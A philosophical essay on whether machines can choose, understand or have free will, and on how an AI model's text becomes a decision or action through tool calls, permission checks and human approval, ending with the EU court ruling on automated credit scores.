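If each idea prompts an average of *k* new ones, then one idea leads to two in all when *k* is 0.5, and to ten when *k* is 0.9. When *k* is 1 or more, the total grows without limit, like the chain reaction in a large enough atomic pile. Turing asked whether a machine could be "supercritical" in this sense, and admitted that the analogy proved nothing. But it does turn a yes-or-no objection into something people could try to measure in each machine.

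The part of the objection that still holds is mostly about goals. The Sokoban network learned its own way of getting boxes onto targets, but it didn't come up with that goal.

### Understanding

A machine might find a new solution without understanding what the problem was about. John Searle made the best-known argument of this kind in "Minds, Brains, and Programs" (1980), with his example of a man who answers questions in Chinese by following rules.

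Suppose the man has the email program's job. He receives a message in Chinese from the customer who wants to move her appointment, along with three draft replies. His rule book tells him how to turn the shapes of the characters into a score for each draft, and he passes the highest-scoring draft through the slot. The draft offers her Friday, which is the right reply. He has compared the drafts and selected the best one, but he doesn't know that they are about an appointment, or even that they are replies.

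1. A computer program works on symbols by their form alone.
2. The man follows the same rules as the program.
3. He doesn't understand the messages.
4. Therefore following the program isn't enough for understanding them.

The example suggests that a choice can be correct without anybody understanding it. If thinking requires understanding, such a choice isn't a thought. But the example doesn't show that the program fails to choose, because the selection depended on a comparison.

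Defenders of the *systems reply* argue that the man is only one component, like a single nerve cell in a brain. If anything understands Chinese, they say, it is the whole system, which includes the rule book, the stored information and the man's notes. Searle answered that the man could memorise the rules and do all the work in his head. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still wouldn't understand a word of Chinese. Defenders respond that his head would then contain two systems, one that understands English and one that understands Chinese, and that the first has no access to what the second understands. Searle thought this assumed what they had to prove.

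Searle has a point, since the only evidence that the second system understands is that it gives good answers. But his own argument infers that nothing in the room understands from the fact that the man doesn't, and the same inference would show that brains don't understand because no nerve cell does. The systems reply therefore blocks his conclusion without establishing that the system understands.

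The Chinese room example also makes the program sound much simpler than it would have to be. A language model with 4 billion parameters does roughly one multiplication per parameter for every token. At one multiplication a second, the man in the room would need about 127 years to produce the first token of his reply. It is harder to know what to expect of a process on that scale than of a man with a book, and so harder to feel sure that nothing in the room understands Chinese.

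Searle's objection applies to any computer, present or future, that is said to understand only because it runs the right program. It doesn't apply to all machines, since Searle regarded the brain as a machine that thinks and allowed that an artificial one with the same causal powers would think too.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) argue in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* that a language model's words would have literal meaning only if the model had certain kinds of intentions, and that it can't plausibly have the right kinds. On this view, a model that writes "I can offer you Friday" hasn't meant anything by it. The customer may still be right to turn up on Friday, because the firm set up the program to make such offers. The argument is only about language models, so it doesn't rule out a machine that has the right intentions. Philosophers also disagree about how much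 an intention requires, as the dispute about model-free robots showed.

### Rationality

Stoljar and Zhang (2024), in *Why ChatGPT doesn't think*, avoid the question of what the words mean to the machine. They ask whether it responds correctly to its evidence, which they treat as part of being rational. Their argument is short:

1. If ChatGPT thinks, it is not rational.
2. If ChatGPT thinks, it is rational, because thinkers are rational by nature.
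3. Therefore ChatGPT doesn't think.

Stoljar and Zhang argue that ChatGPT doesn't think, because thinking would require it to be rational and it is not. On their view, ChatGPT can lack rationality as a stone does, by not responding to evidence, without being irrational in the blameworthy way a careless person is.

The argument depends on what "rational by nature" means. People ignore evidence, and in the experiment on choice blindness some defended choices they had never made. The second premise therefore can't require a thinker to respond correctly every time. If it requires a thinker to do so most of the time, someone has to measure how often ChatGPT does, and a newer version might pass where an older one failed. If it requires something stricter, its defenders have to make sure ordinary people still meet it.

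Gottlieb, Kemp and Trager (2026), in *How LLMs Might Think*, reply that language models might think without being rational. They call such thinking arational and associative. For example, the smell of bread may remind someone of her grandmother's kitchen. Something has gone through her mind, but the smell isn't evidence about the kitchen, and she hasn't reasoned well or badly. Gottlieb, Kemp and Trager claim only that if language models think, they probably think in this way.

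On this view, a language model has thoughts, but its choices are less impressive. A model that offers Friday because "Friday" often follows messages like the customer's is closer to the walker who turns left out of habit than to the one who has heard about the flood. The experiments in the previous section don't settle whether models do more than associate. Claude seemed to reason from Dallas to Texas to Austin, but it could also have gone from the state to its capital by association. A better test would use problems in which association leads to the wrong answer and the evidence leads to the right one.

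Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever reject the objection altogether. In *Going Whole Hog* (2025) they argue that sophisticated language models have beliefs, desires, knowledge and intentions. They start from easily observed behavior, such as answering questions and making suggestions, and draw on ordinary connections between mental abilities. Answering a question is a sign of knowing something, knowing something involves believing it, and acting involves intending. They accept that models invent facts and make mistakes in reasoning, but reply that people do too, and nobody concludes that people have no minds. They also argue that a model shouldn't be dismissed as "just" a predictor of words, because a low-level description of how something works doesn't rule out a higher-level one.

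Cappelen and Dever's case is weakest at its first step, which infers that a machine knows things because it seems to answer questions. Block's lookup table of conversations also seems to answer questions, so either it knows things or seeming to answer isn't enough. Cappelen and Dever can reasonably reply that answers are evidence of knowledge and that discovering a lookup table would defeat that evidence, but then what goes on inside a machine matters after all. They also leave consciousness out of their argument, so it doesn't address critics who think a machine has to feel something.

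Stoljar and Zhang's objection is the narrowest of those discussed here. It concerns ChatGPT and similar systems, and would not apply to a machine that responded correctly to its evidence.

### Behaving "as if"

A critic can accept all the behaviour that Cappelen and Dever describe and still say the machine only behaves as if it knew or wanted something. The neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson said in 1949 that he wouldn't agree that a machine equalled a brain until it wrote a sonnet "because of thoughts and emotions felt". Turing answered that, on the most extreme form of this view, the only way to be sure a machine thinks is to be the machine. The same would be true of other people, but we normally adopt the "polite convention that everyone thinks". He imagined a machine that could defend its sonnet in an oral examination, explaining for instance that nobody wants to be compared to a winter's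 day.

Mays thought that Turing had offered a false alternative, because we can know our own feelings directly and still have good indirect knowledge of other people's. He also argued that a good sonnet does not prove that feelings caused it, since relays or monkeys at typewriters might have produced it. He objected to Turing's vocabulary too, citing Hartree's warning that words like "choice" and "judgment" can mislead when applied to mechanisms.

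Mays's objection applies to every machine, but partly by definition. He admitted that the puzzle is in a sense "of our own making", because we use "machine" to mean something without an inner life. If somebody built one that had thoughts and feelings, he said, it would no longer be what we now call a machine, and we would need a new word for it. The factual question of whether anyone could build it would remain.

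The philosopher Daniel Dennett developed the most general reply to "as if". He distinguished three ways of predicting what something will do. From the *physical stance*, we use its material state and the laws of physics. From the *design stance*, we assume it will work as its designer intended, as when we expect an alarm clock to ring at seven. From the *intentional stance*, we treat it as a rational agent, work out what it should believe and want in its position, and predict that it will act to get what it wants.

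Someone playing a strong chess program can't calculate its voltages, and reading its code wouldn't help much during a game. But she can predict that it will take her queen if she leaves it undefended, because it "wants" to win and "sees" the opportunity. Dennett held that if we can reliably predict a system's behaviour in this way, it really does have beliefs and desires. In his view, no further fact separates having them from behaving as if one had them, in machines or in people. McCarthy treated his thermostat similarly, and Dennett also accepted thermostats as a very simple case.

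Critics usually object that if a machine thinks because treating it as a thinker helps us predict it, then thought depends on the observer. Searle pointed out that we also say a lawn is thirsty, which helps us predict that it will turn brown, although it doesn't want anything. An observer who could predict everything from physics would not need to attribute beliefs to a chess program or a person, but it would be odd if her ability to do so meant that the person had no thoughts.

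Dennett replied that such an observer would miss something real. Suppose a woman says on the telephone that she will be home by six. The observer could use physics to predict where each of her atoms will be, but would treat her journey by car and her journey by bus as two unrelated events. Anyone who knows that she intends to get home can see what the journeys have in common and predict that she will probably take the bus if the car won't start. Dennett thought that such patterns exist whether or not anybody notices them, though we need the intentional stance to see them. This also helps with the lawn, because saying that it wants water adds almost nothing to a plain description of what dry grass does.

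The reply works better against critics who say the machine's beliefs are invented than against those who care how it reaches its choice. Only one of Shah's two noughts-and-crosses programs looks ahead, yet both can be predicted equally well from the intentional stance.

The chess network Leela is a more awkward example for Dennett. In the "forgotten" puzzles, an opponent who saw Leela play a quiet move would naturally have concluded that it had missed the winning sacrifice. That conclusion would have fitted Leela's play but been wrong, so there was a fact about how Leela chose that didn't depend on the opponent's interpretation.

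## Could a machine that follows its program have chosen otherwise?

In the "forgotten" chess puzzles, Leela's look-ahead found the winning sacrifice, but the network played a quiet move. Given the same position, it would play the same move every time. Researchers could get it to play the sacrifice, but only by changing its internal activity. In *Possibility and Could-ness*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky imagines someone objecting that a machine can't make choices because it couldn't have done otherwise.

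1. Anyone who chooses has at least two options and could take either.
2. A deterministic program in a given state, with a given input, can produce only one output.
3. So the program could never have taken any of its other options.
4. Therefore it doesn't choose.

A system is *deterministic* if its complete state at one time and the laws it follows allow only one state at any later time. The signpost program still chooses in the sense that its selection depends on a comparison of the roads. The objection is that this sense is too weak, because a real choice requires a second road that the chooser could have taken.

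The same objection may apply to people. If the laws of physics are deterministic, the state of the walker's brain and surroundings determined which road she took. Philosophers usually discuss this as the problem of *free will*, the capacity to choose and control one's own actions.

### Roulette wheels and radium

In his 1951 broadcast *Can Digital Computers Think?*, Turing said that behaving like a brain seems to involve free will, but a program completely determines what a computer does. He suggested that the feeling of free will might be an illusion, which would put people and computers in the same position. Or people might really have free will that their behaviour doesn't reveal, in which case even a machine that imitated a person perfectly would be "a mere sham". He didn't know how anyone could decide between these two possibilities.

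Turing said that a machine that imitates a brain must appear to have free will. One way to do this is to make its behaviour depend on a roulette wheel or a supply of radium, whose atoms decay at moments nobody can predict. He thought this was unnecessary, since it is easy to design a machine that looks random to anyone who doesn't know how it works. He also said that a random element would not solve the main problem of how to program a machine to think.

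Language models usually have a random element already. They select each token by a weighted random draw, so the same model can give different answers to the same question. Step 2 of the objection therefore doesn't apply to them, but the randomness doesn't give the model any more control over its answer.

The planning robot shows why. The left door is marked closed on its map, so going left is worth 0 and going right is worth 6. Suppose an engineer adds some radium that sends the robot down the worse route on one trip in ten. The average value of a trip falls from 6 to 0.9 × 6 + 0.1 × 0 = 5.4. The robot is now harder to predict, and on any trip it really could go either way. But when it drives to the closed door, it goes against everything on its map, and nobody would say it had gained control over its route.

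The radium determines only when the robot makes its random trips. Those trips can still help the robot discover that the door has reopened, but the benefit comes from what it learns and how it later uses that information.

### List's three conditions

In *Can AI systems have free will?* (2024), the philosopher Christian List says that a system has free will if it meets three conditions, none of which requires it to be unpredictable or to break the laws of nature.

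- *Intentional agency*: it acts towards goals because of states such as beliefs and desires.
- *Alternative possibilities*: at least sometimes, it has more than one course of action to choose from.
- *Causal control*: its beliefs, desires and intentions make the difference to what it does.

List bases these conditions on how people ordinarily judge each other. A court may hold someone responsible for a crime she planned but not for harm she caused while sleepwalking. It doesn't ask whether she could have broken the laws of physics, or whether she controlled everything that formed her character.

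List tests whether a machine meets the conditions by asking whether treating it as an agent with options and control explains it better than the alternatives do. He takes this method from Dennett's intentional stance, but allows that a good explanation may only be evidence of a real capacity, as a driving licence is evidence that its holder can drive.

The email program might meet the first condition. List defines beliefs as representations of how things are, and desires as representations of a state to bring about or as rankings of such states. The program's calendar shows a clash on Thursday, and the program ranks replies by how well they would serve the customer. Some philosophers would require more than this to call it belief or desire.

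List thinks anything that meets the first condition also meets the second. Someone who asks why the program offered Friday usually wants to know why it didn't offer Thursday instead. Anyone who answers by mentioning the clash is treating Thursday as an option the program turned down.

For causal control, List requires two things to be true of the state that explains an action.

1. Without that state, the system would not have performed the action.
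2. With that state, it would also have performed the action in other, similar circumstances.

If the record of the clash controls the program's offer, deleting the record should make the program agree to Thursday, while rewording the customer's message should make no difference. The exact pattern of electrical charges in the computer doesn't control the offer in this sense, because the program would still have offered Friday if the pattern had been slightly different. List concludes that the best explanation of an action may refer to a system's representations and goals, even though physical processes carry out the whole action.

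The steering experiments come close to testing this condition. Changing the Sokoban network's planned routes usually changed where it went, but Leela's look-ahead had much less effect on its moves in the forgotten puzzles.

### Thirty moves or one

Alternative possibilities are the hardest condition for a deterministic machine to meet. According to List, almost 60 per cent of professional philosophers in a recent survey were *compatibilists*, who think free will can exist even if determinism is true. Many compatibilists drop the requirement that the agent could have done otherwise, or weaken it to say that she would have done otherwise if she had wanted to. List keeps the requirement and argues that what is possible depends on the level at which we describe the system.

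An earlier paper, *The Naturalistic Case for Free Will*, explains how a machine that follows its program could have chosen otherwise. Many physical states of a brain or computer can fit the same description of what an agent believes and wants, just as many arrangements of molecules can have the same temperature. The laws of physics may allow only one future for each physical state, but if those futures differ, more than one is possible given the description of the agent.

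Suppose a chess program has 30 legal moves. Its complete physical state includes everything in its memory, such as the time on its clock and analysis left over from its previous turn. The table gives three possible states, with invented moves.

| Complete state of the machine | Description of it as a player | Next move |
|---|---|---|
| 60 seconds left, earlier analysis in memory | It is in this position and wants to win | Rook to e1 |
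| 60 seconds left, memory empty | The same | Knight to d5 |
| 5 seconds left, memory empty | The same | Queen to c2 |

Each physical state leads to exactly one move. The description in the middle column fits all three states, so anyone who knows only that description has to regard three moves as possible.

Critics reply that the other moves only look possible because the description leaves something out. List answers that unemployment doesn't appear in physics either, yet nobody concludes that it is unreal. If our best explanations of agents treat them as having several options, he thinks we should accept that they do. The full physical state allows only one move, but that is a fact about a different level.

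This is a reasonable account of how people use the word "could". When a chess player says she could have moved her rook, she normally means that the rules allowed it and nothing prevented her, and she isn't making a claim about her neurons. But whether this machine, with exactly these digits in its memory, could have played another move is a question about the physical level, and List answers that it could not have.

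The table also leaves far fewer than 30 moves open. A strong program might never give its queen away for nothing, whatever its clock showed or its memory held. List uses a different argument to count all 30 moves as options, based on the distinction that theories of choice make between the options an agent has and those it will take. On this view, giving away the queen is an option because the rules allow it, even if no state of the program would lead to it.

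List doesn't think a chess computer has free will. He says we can describe it equally well as an agent choosing the best move or as a device that follows a fixed rule from each position to the next. He attributes free will only where treating the system as an agent gives a better explanation, as it does for people and might for a very complex AI system.

That conclusion seems too hasty for a strong chess program. Nobody can write out its rule position by position, and the only short way to state the rule is that the program plays the move it evaluates as best. List admits in a footnote that such a rule may still depend on the idea of choice.

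His test also means that if researchers found a simple mechanical explanation of a language model, we would lose our reason for saying that it chooses freely. List accepts that the case for human free will would similarly fail if science no longer needed to explain people as agents who make choices.

### Evaluating the move it will not make

The computer scientist Gary Drescher thinks a machine can choose even if only one future is possible in every sense. He calls such a machine a choice machine, but unlike Turing's machine of that name, it doesn't wait for an operator. In *Choice Machines, Causality, and Cooperation*, Drescher (2009) imagines a computer simulation containing an agent with fruit on its right and a cliff on its left. The program fixes everything that happens there. The agent works out that it would get the fruit if it moved right and would fall if it moved left. It prefers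 the fruit, so it moves right.

The agent was never going to move left, but it had to consider doing so, because what it worked out about the cliff is part of why it stayed away. An agent that skipped the calculation, on the grounds that nothing it did could alter the future, would get the fruit less often. Drescher says that denying the agent chose because its move was inevitable makes no more sense than denying a computer added a list of numbers because the total was inevitable. Clark, in a 2006 review of Drescher's book *Good and Real*, quotes a similar comparison with a motor, which exerts force even if the result was inevitable.

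On this account, the alternatives that a choice needs are the ones in the agent's calculation. A chess program that compares 30 moves chooses one of them, even though it was always going to reject the other 29. Berkeley's relay computer doesn't meet this standard because it never examines its two processes.

List considers the related idea that options are only possibilities an agent imagines, but rejects it because people would then be wrong whenever they thought they had more than one option. Drescher's agent can avoid that mistake. It needs to believe that it would fall if it moved left, which is true, and it can leave open which way it will go until it has finished comparing.

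Drescher admits that he has no full theory of what "would" means here, and his own use of it leads to a strange result. In a deterministic world, if he had raised his hand today, the universe a billion years ago would have had to be in a state that led to his raising it. He concludes that we have a choice about some things we can't cause.

He applies this to *Newcomb's problem*, in which a person may take either a closed box alone or the closed box and a visible $1,000. A very reliable predictor has already put $1 million in the closed box if it predicted she would take only that box, and nothing if it predicted she would take both. Drescher says she should take only the closed box, although her choice can't change what is in it. Many people disagree, but one can accept his account of choosing without accepting this answer, because the agent beside the cliff only has to predict where each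 path leads.

### Is an open choice just luck?

The philosopher Ville Kokko argues in *How to Amend Christian List's Theory on Free Will* (2023) that List's open options bring back the problem with the radium. Suppose a woman has good reasons to choose A and none to choose B. If she might choose B with all her reasons unchanged, she is less able to act on her reasons than someone who would certainly choose A. A one-in-a-million chance of B would hardly matter, but Kokko thinks any effect this kind of openness has is harmful.

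List and Wlodek Rabinowicz had already developed an answer to the general worry about luck. List says that an agent can have several options without selecting among them at random. A woman may endorse option A and choose it because she intends to, even though option B was available. The religious reformer Martin Luther supposedly said, "Here I stand; I can do no other." List takes him to mean that he could have withdrawn his criticisms of the Church, but only by abandoning his values.

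Kokko asks what happens once we include those values in the description of the agent. If Luther might still have withdrawn his criticisms, he was lucky that he didn't. If he couldn't have, his state of mind allowed only one choice, and List says determinism at that level would rule out free will.

Kokko recommends accepting that the agent's reasons determine the choice. The options should be open in the sense that nothing but those reasons rules any of them out. A kleptomaniac who steals in every shop isn't free in this sense, because her reasons for not stealing have no effect on what she does.

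This version seems better than List's, and it suits machines well. The rules of chess leave the program 30 moves, and it picks one by evaluating them. If the position gave it a reason to play a different move, it would. The planning robot would gain nothing from being able to drive to a closed door for no reason. Kokko concedes that the proposal won't satisfy people who think a choice is free only if nothing, not even their own reasons, settled it in advance.

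### Does choosing need experience?

List holds that a system could have free will without being conscious. In the master's thesis *Choice Paralysis*, MacBride (2023) argues that such a system might be unable to choose. The argument starts from the ambiguity of language. "I want to make a replica of Thoreau's desk at Walden Pond" could mean that the desk stood at Walden Pond or that the speaker wants to build the replica there. Other people may have to ask which is meant, but the speaker normally knows. MacBride thinks the speaker knows because thinking one thought is a different experience from thinking the other.

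MacBride applies this to Jean-Paul Sartre's example of a student who had to choose between joining the Free French forces to avenge his brother and staying at home with his mother. MacBride calls the student Pierre. To weigh the options, Pierre has to know what he means by "I love my mother", and according to MacBride he knows it from what loving her has been like. Without any experience, his own thoughts would have no settled meaning, and he could never decide between the two.

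List treats free will as something an outside observer can identify, and consciousness as something that exists from a subject's own point of view. He regards them as separate capacities, even if people and many animals have both. He adds that a being that behaved exactly like a person but felt nothing seems at least conceivable, and that it would meet all three of his conditions for free will.

MacBride's argument is more persuasive about Pierre than about choice in general. Chess programs don't get stuck, though nobody has shown that they feel anything. MacBride could reply that they select moves without their internal states meaning anything definite, but then the argument would no longer imply paralysis and would be closer to Searle's objection about understanding. According to a rival theory, which MacBride discusses and rejects, a thought gets its meaning from its causal connections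 with the world. On that theory, a robot that began looking up trains to Walden Pond would have given some evidence of which desk-making plan it had in mind.

### Who answers for the choice

Suppose the email program meets List's three conditions and promises a customer a £500 refund that the firm doesn't owe her. We could then sensibly ask for the program's reasons, such as a misread invoice, and correct whatever led it to the promise. But List says that moral responsibility requires both free will and the capacity for moral thought. He thinks animals probably lack that capacity, although they may have free will. The program could track invoices and refunds without understanding why misleading people is wrong.

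Two philosophers at Sharif University of Technology in Tehran argue in *The Pragmatist Approach to Ascribing Free Will to Artificial Intelligence* that List confuses functional autonomy, the ability to choose and adapt without people intervening at the time, with the kind of free will that carries responsibility. They fear that developers will escape blame by saying "the system decided, not us".

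The accusation is only partly fair, because List separates free will from responsibility. The paper also claims that he gives an agent's higher-level states no causal role, which is hard to reconcile with his third condition. But he does call something "free will" that falls short of responsibility, and a firm looking for an excuse could exploit that.

The paper's better argument draws on the philosopher Robert Kane, who held that free agents must be the ultimate source of their own goals. A program gets its goals from a developer or owner. List can reply that nobody controls everything that shaped them. But a person can come to reject the goals they grew up with, and the two philosophers say that "strong free will" requires the ability to revise one's ultimate goals in light of one's values. They think this requires consciousness and emotions such as guilt and pride. Part of their evidence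 is that people attribute free will to robots only if they assume the robots are conscious, but this is better evidence of how people use the words than of what free will requires.

List also discusses the philosopher Sven Nyholm's view that such a machine acts in collaboration with people, who start, supervise and manage what it does. List replies that a system that acts only when prompted may still choose freely while it is active, much as a hibernating animal is still an agent when it wakes. Both could be right about the refund, because the firm could have had a part in the promise even if the program chose to make it.

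Blaming one party also doesn't automatically excuse another. If a new employee had promised the refund, her manager might also be at fault for letting her make such promises unchecked. List compares AI systems with corporations, which he also regards as agents that make choices. Courts can fine a company without excusing the directors who ran it badly. Unlike a company, the email program has no money to pay a fine, so the customer would have to take her complaint to the firm even if the program made the promise freely in List's sense.

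## When does a choice become a decision, and a decision an action?

When an email program drafts a promise of a £500 refund, nobody is accountable for it if the firm's owner deletes the draft, but the firm may have to pay if the program sends it. The program may have compared its options in the same way in both cases, so the difference is what happened after it chose. Philosophers have long asked how a person gets from working out what to do to doing it, and engineers and judges now have to ask the same about software.

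### Reasoning that ends in action

In *On the Motion of Animals*, Aristotle describes someone who needs a covering and reasons like this.

1. I need a covering.
2. A cloak is a covering.
3. So I need a cloak.
4. What I need, I have to make.
5. So I have to make a cloak.

Aristotle held that the conclusion of practical reasoning is itself an action. Someone who concludes that she should make a cloak starts making it straight away unless something prevents her, whereas reasoning about facts ends in a belief. By this standard, a chatbot that prints "Offer her Friday" has only reached a belief about what somebody should do, if it has beliefs at all, and hasn't finished reasoning about what to do.

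People often reach such a conclusion without acting on it. The person might have no wool, which Aristotle allows for, or she might be lazy. The hardest case for him is when she concludes on Monday that she will make the cloak on Saturday. Nothing has prevented her and nothing has gone wrong, but she has decided five days before she acts.

The American philosopher Donald Davidson asked what makes an event an action. In his 1963 example, a man flips a switch, turns on the light, illuminates the room and, without knowing it, alerts a prowler that he is at home. Davidson counted this as one event with four descriptions. He later proposed that an event is a person's action if it is intentional under at least one description. The man meant to flip the switch, so alerting the prowler was also his action, though he did not do it intentionally. If he had tripped and fallen against the switch, turning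 on the light would not have been his action.

The email program's reply can also be described in several ways. The program sent a message, offered the customer Friday and, because the calendar was out of date, double-booked the firm's only van. If it sent the message intentionally, then double-booking the van was its action too. But many philosophers deny that a program intends anything, and in their view none of these was an action in Davidson's sense. Defining an action as a change that a system makes because of what it selected avoids this dispute, but under that definition a thermostat also acts.

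The AI researcher Francis Rhys Ward and his colleagues propose a formal definition of the intention with which an agent acts, based on its reasons for choosing as it did. They use it to infer the intentions of reinforcement learning systems and language models from their behaviour. If the definition works, people could apply Davidson's test to a program without first settling whether it understands anything. But a critic who thinks machines only behave as if they had intentions will not accept behaviour as evidence.

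Davidson also noticed that a person's reasons for doing something can cause it to happen without the person doing it on purpose. Suppose a climber is holding another man on a rope. He wants to be rid of the weight and knows that loosening his grip would do it. The thought unnerves him so much that his hand slips. His desire and belief caused the other man's fall, but he didn't let go on purpose. Davidson admitted that he couldn't say exactly which ways of causing a movement make it an action, and the same problem arises for software.

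### Settling the question

Bratman (1984), in *Two Faces of Intention*, argued against Davidson that an intention is a separate state of mind that forms part of a plan, not just a desire combined with a belief. Once the woman intends on Monday to make the cloak on Saturday, she has settled what she will do that day, so she stops weighing other uses of the time and turns down invitations that would clash. She also starts planning the steps, such as buying wool by Friday.

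Queuing the Friday reply for five o'clock settles the matter for the email program in a similar way.

Bratman thought people need intentions partly because they have little time to think. In 1988 he and the computer scientists David Israel and Martha Pollack designed a planning program on this principle. If an option clashed with its existing plans, the program would normally discard it without evaluating it, but it would reconsider those plans if the option looked important enough.

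A firm might do well to make a habit of never reopening settled bookings, because reopening them takes time, even though the habit will sometimes leave it with the worse option. In a later paper on the stability of intention, Bratman accepts that one can judge such habits by their results, but he sets limits on this for people. Otherwise, a person might keep to a plan merely out of habit when she could see that dropping it would be better. He conjectures that judging habits by results alone may suit an AI planner with limited resources.

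*Plans, Planning, and Intention*, an abstract for a 2026 philosophy conference, uses reinforcement learning to argue against Bratman's account, in which a person deliberates, forms an intention and then plans the means. The abstract describes planning as simulating the outcomes of future decisions with a model of the environment. On this view, planning is how a person deliberates, so Bratman's order would be wrong.

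Psychologists study this kind of planning with tasks in which one choice affects which options come next. Suppose a visitor to a town wants lunch. The red bus goes to the harbour seven times in ten and otherwise to the market, and the blue bus does the reverse. The best café at the harbour is worth 4 to her, and the best one at the market is worth 9.

red bus: 0.7 × 4 + 0.3 × 9 = 5.5

blue bus: 0.3 × 4 + 0.7 × 9 = 7.5

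She takes the blue bus. If the café at the market closes and the next best one there is worth only 2, the totals become 3.4 for red and 2.6 for blue, and she takes the red bus. Each total combines the value of a lunch with the chance of getting to it, so she selects the end and the means in one calculation.

This is a good objection to the idea that people fix their ends first and think about means afterwards. Plenty of people give up on a restaurant when they learn how long the trip would take. The objection is weaker against the claim that intentions end deliberation, because the simulation only produces two numbers, and at some point the visitor has to stop calculating and get on a bus. Reinforcement learning has a counterpart to Bratman's intentions, which the abstract mentions. Researchers group small actions, such as the arm movements for picking up a drink, into larger units called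 *options*. An option includes a rule for when to stop, so a system can follow it through without comparing alternatives at every step.

A system that doesn't commit to one plan can fail to complete any. The chess network that Ruoss and colleagues built sometimes switched between winning lines and never finished either.

Another 2026 abstract, *Beyond Deliberation*, questions whether human intentions are as stable as Bratman supposed. In its example, a woman intends to pursue a career that suits her. Months later, she has never reconsidered the plan and has learned nothing decisive, but it no longer moves her because her disappointments now come to mind more easily. The queued reply, by contrast, will go out at five even if the program would by then score another reply higher. This makes the program more reliable than the woman, though not necessarily wiser.

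In *Minimalism about Intention*, Tenenbaum argues that intentions should play a far more modest role in the theory of practical reason, and that actions should again play the main one. That emphasis makes sense for the customer, who cares what was in the queue only if the program sent it.

### From text to tool call

A language model produces only text, so whether it decides or acts depends on what other software does with the text. In the usual design, a program runs the model in a loop.

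```
repeat:
    text = output of the model, given the conversation so far
    if text contains no tool call:
        show text to the user and stop
    call = the tool and inputs named in text
    if the permission check passes call:
        result = output of the tool
    else:
        result = "not permitted"
    add text and result to the conversation
```

Suppose the model has read the customer's message, checked the calendar and settled on Friday. It then writes a tool call.

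```
{"tool": "send_email",
 "to": "customer",
 "text": "Thursday is full, but we could do Friday at 10."}
```

In the probe experiments, a model's activations often predicted, before it wrote any reasoning, whether it would call a tool. But at that stage nothing has happened outside the model. Even the finished call is only a string of characters. The surrounding software *parses* it, separating the tool's name from the inputs and checking that both have the right form. If the model has left out a bracket, the software may return an error message instead of running the tool, and the model can try again.

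A permission check comes next. It may be a list of tools that the model can use freely, a limit on the size of a refund, or a button for the firm's owner to press. If the call passes, the mail tool runs and the customer receives an offer. The system is an agent because the software then adds a line such as "message sent" to the conversation, which the model reads as input when it next runs.

The text stops being advice at the permission check. One can tell whether it has stopped by asking what will happen if nobody does anything more.

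| Setting of the check | If nobody does anything | What the model's text amounts to |
|---|---|---|
| The owner has to approve each reply | The reply stays unsent | Advice, until the owner decides |
| Replies go out at five unless the owner cancels them | The customer gets the reply at five | A decision, and later an action |
| Replies go out immediately | The customer gets the reply at once | A decision and, a moment later, an action |

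The model may write the same characters in all three cases, and it may have no information about which setting applies. A setting outside the model can still turn its advice into a decision, much as context changes what human speech does. A registrar who reads out the words of a marriage ceremony at a rehearsal doesn't marry anyone, but reading the same words at the wedding the next day does marry the couple. So the model and the software around it decide together, just as Turing's choice machine needs no outside operator once we count the operator as part of the machine.

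A decision can also fail to become an action. If the mail server is down, the program has decided to offer Friday but hasn't offered it. An offer can also go out without a decision to make it. Suppose the owner asks what a tool call looks like, and the model replies with the example above. A badly written parser might treat the example as a real call and send the email. The model's text would have caused the offer, although the model had selected only an explanation. This resembles the climber whose thought of letting go made his hand slip. An engineer would call it a bug and fix it by having the software run a call only when the model has issued it as one.

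Tools also differ in how much they change. Looking up Thursday in the calendar changes almost nothing, while a refund moves money, so it is reasonable to require a person's approval for some calls and not others. The US Department of Defense applies this principle to software that developers write with AI. According to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*, guidance that took effect in September 2026 treats AI-generated code as unverified input and requires a person to approve any AI-generated change to functions on which security or safety depends.

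The model's text, when it needs human approval, counts as advice only if the person really considers it. An owner who presses "approve" two hundred times a day without reading has the power to decide but hardly uses it. The table doesn't show this, because it records only what would happen if she did nothing.

### Four stages of a loan

Engineers had to divide up such work long before language models existed. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) distinguishes four functions that a machine can take over: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision and implementing an action. Processing a loan application involves all four, and designers can automate each to a different degree, from fully manual to fully automatic.

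| Stage | If people do it | If software does it |
|---|---|---|
| Acquiring information | A clerk asks for payslips and bank statements | The software fetches the applicant's payment records |
| Analysing information | A clerk judges how likely she is to repay | The software calculates a probability |
| Selecting a decision | A manager approves or refuses the loan | The software compares the probability with a threshold |
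| Implementing an action | A clerk pays out the money or posts a refusal | The software transfers the money or sends the refusal |

A lender might automate the first two stages and leave the third to a manager. It would then seem that the software informs and the manager decides. But the manager's part may be very small. Suppose that the lender earns €600 on a €10,000 loan if the applicant repays it and loses €8,000 on average if she doesn't. If *p* is the probability that she repays, the lender can expect to make

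600*p* − 8,000(1 − *p*)

euros. This is above zero only if *p* is greater than 8,000/8,600, or about 93 per cent. An applicant with a score of 90 per cent would cost the lender €260 on average, so a manager who wants to make money and knows nothing else about her will refuse. Once the lender has adopted the formula, the analysis leaves the manager nothing to select.

The four stages therefore help locate what a machine does, but they don't show who really decides. The third stage includes both software that recommends a refusal and software that issues one, so it doesn't separate advice from decision. Parasuraman and colleagues thought designers should judge automation mainly by what it does to the people who work with it, including whether they grow complacent or lose their skills. For example, a manager who has seen a thousand sensible scores may stop checking for errors, such as a score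 based on someone else's unpaid bill.

### A score that counts as a decision

In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the Court of Justice of the European Union had to rule on whether such a score is a decision. A lender had refused a loan to a woman known as OQ after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. She asked SCHUFA what data it held on her and demanded that it erase some that she said was wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and described its method in general terms, but withheld the details as a trade secret. It added that it only supplied information and that its business partners made the actual decisions.

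Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people a right not to be subject to certain automated decisions. A German court asked whether calculating a score could count as such a decision. The Court of Justice looked for three conditions.

1. There has to be a decision. The regulation doesn't define the word, but its preamble uses it broadly enough to include a "measure" that affects someone, so it can include the result of calculating a person's creditworthiness.
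2. The decision has to rest solely on automated processing. SCHUFA calculated its scores automatically.
3. The decision has to have legal effects or affect the person in a similarly significant way. The German court had found that a bank refuses the loan in almost all cases when the score is too low.

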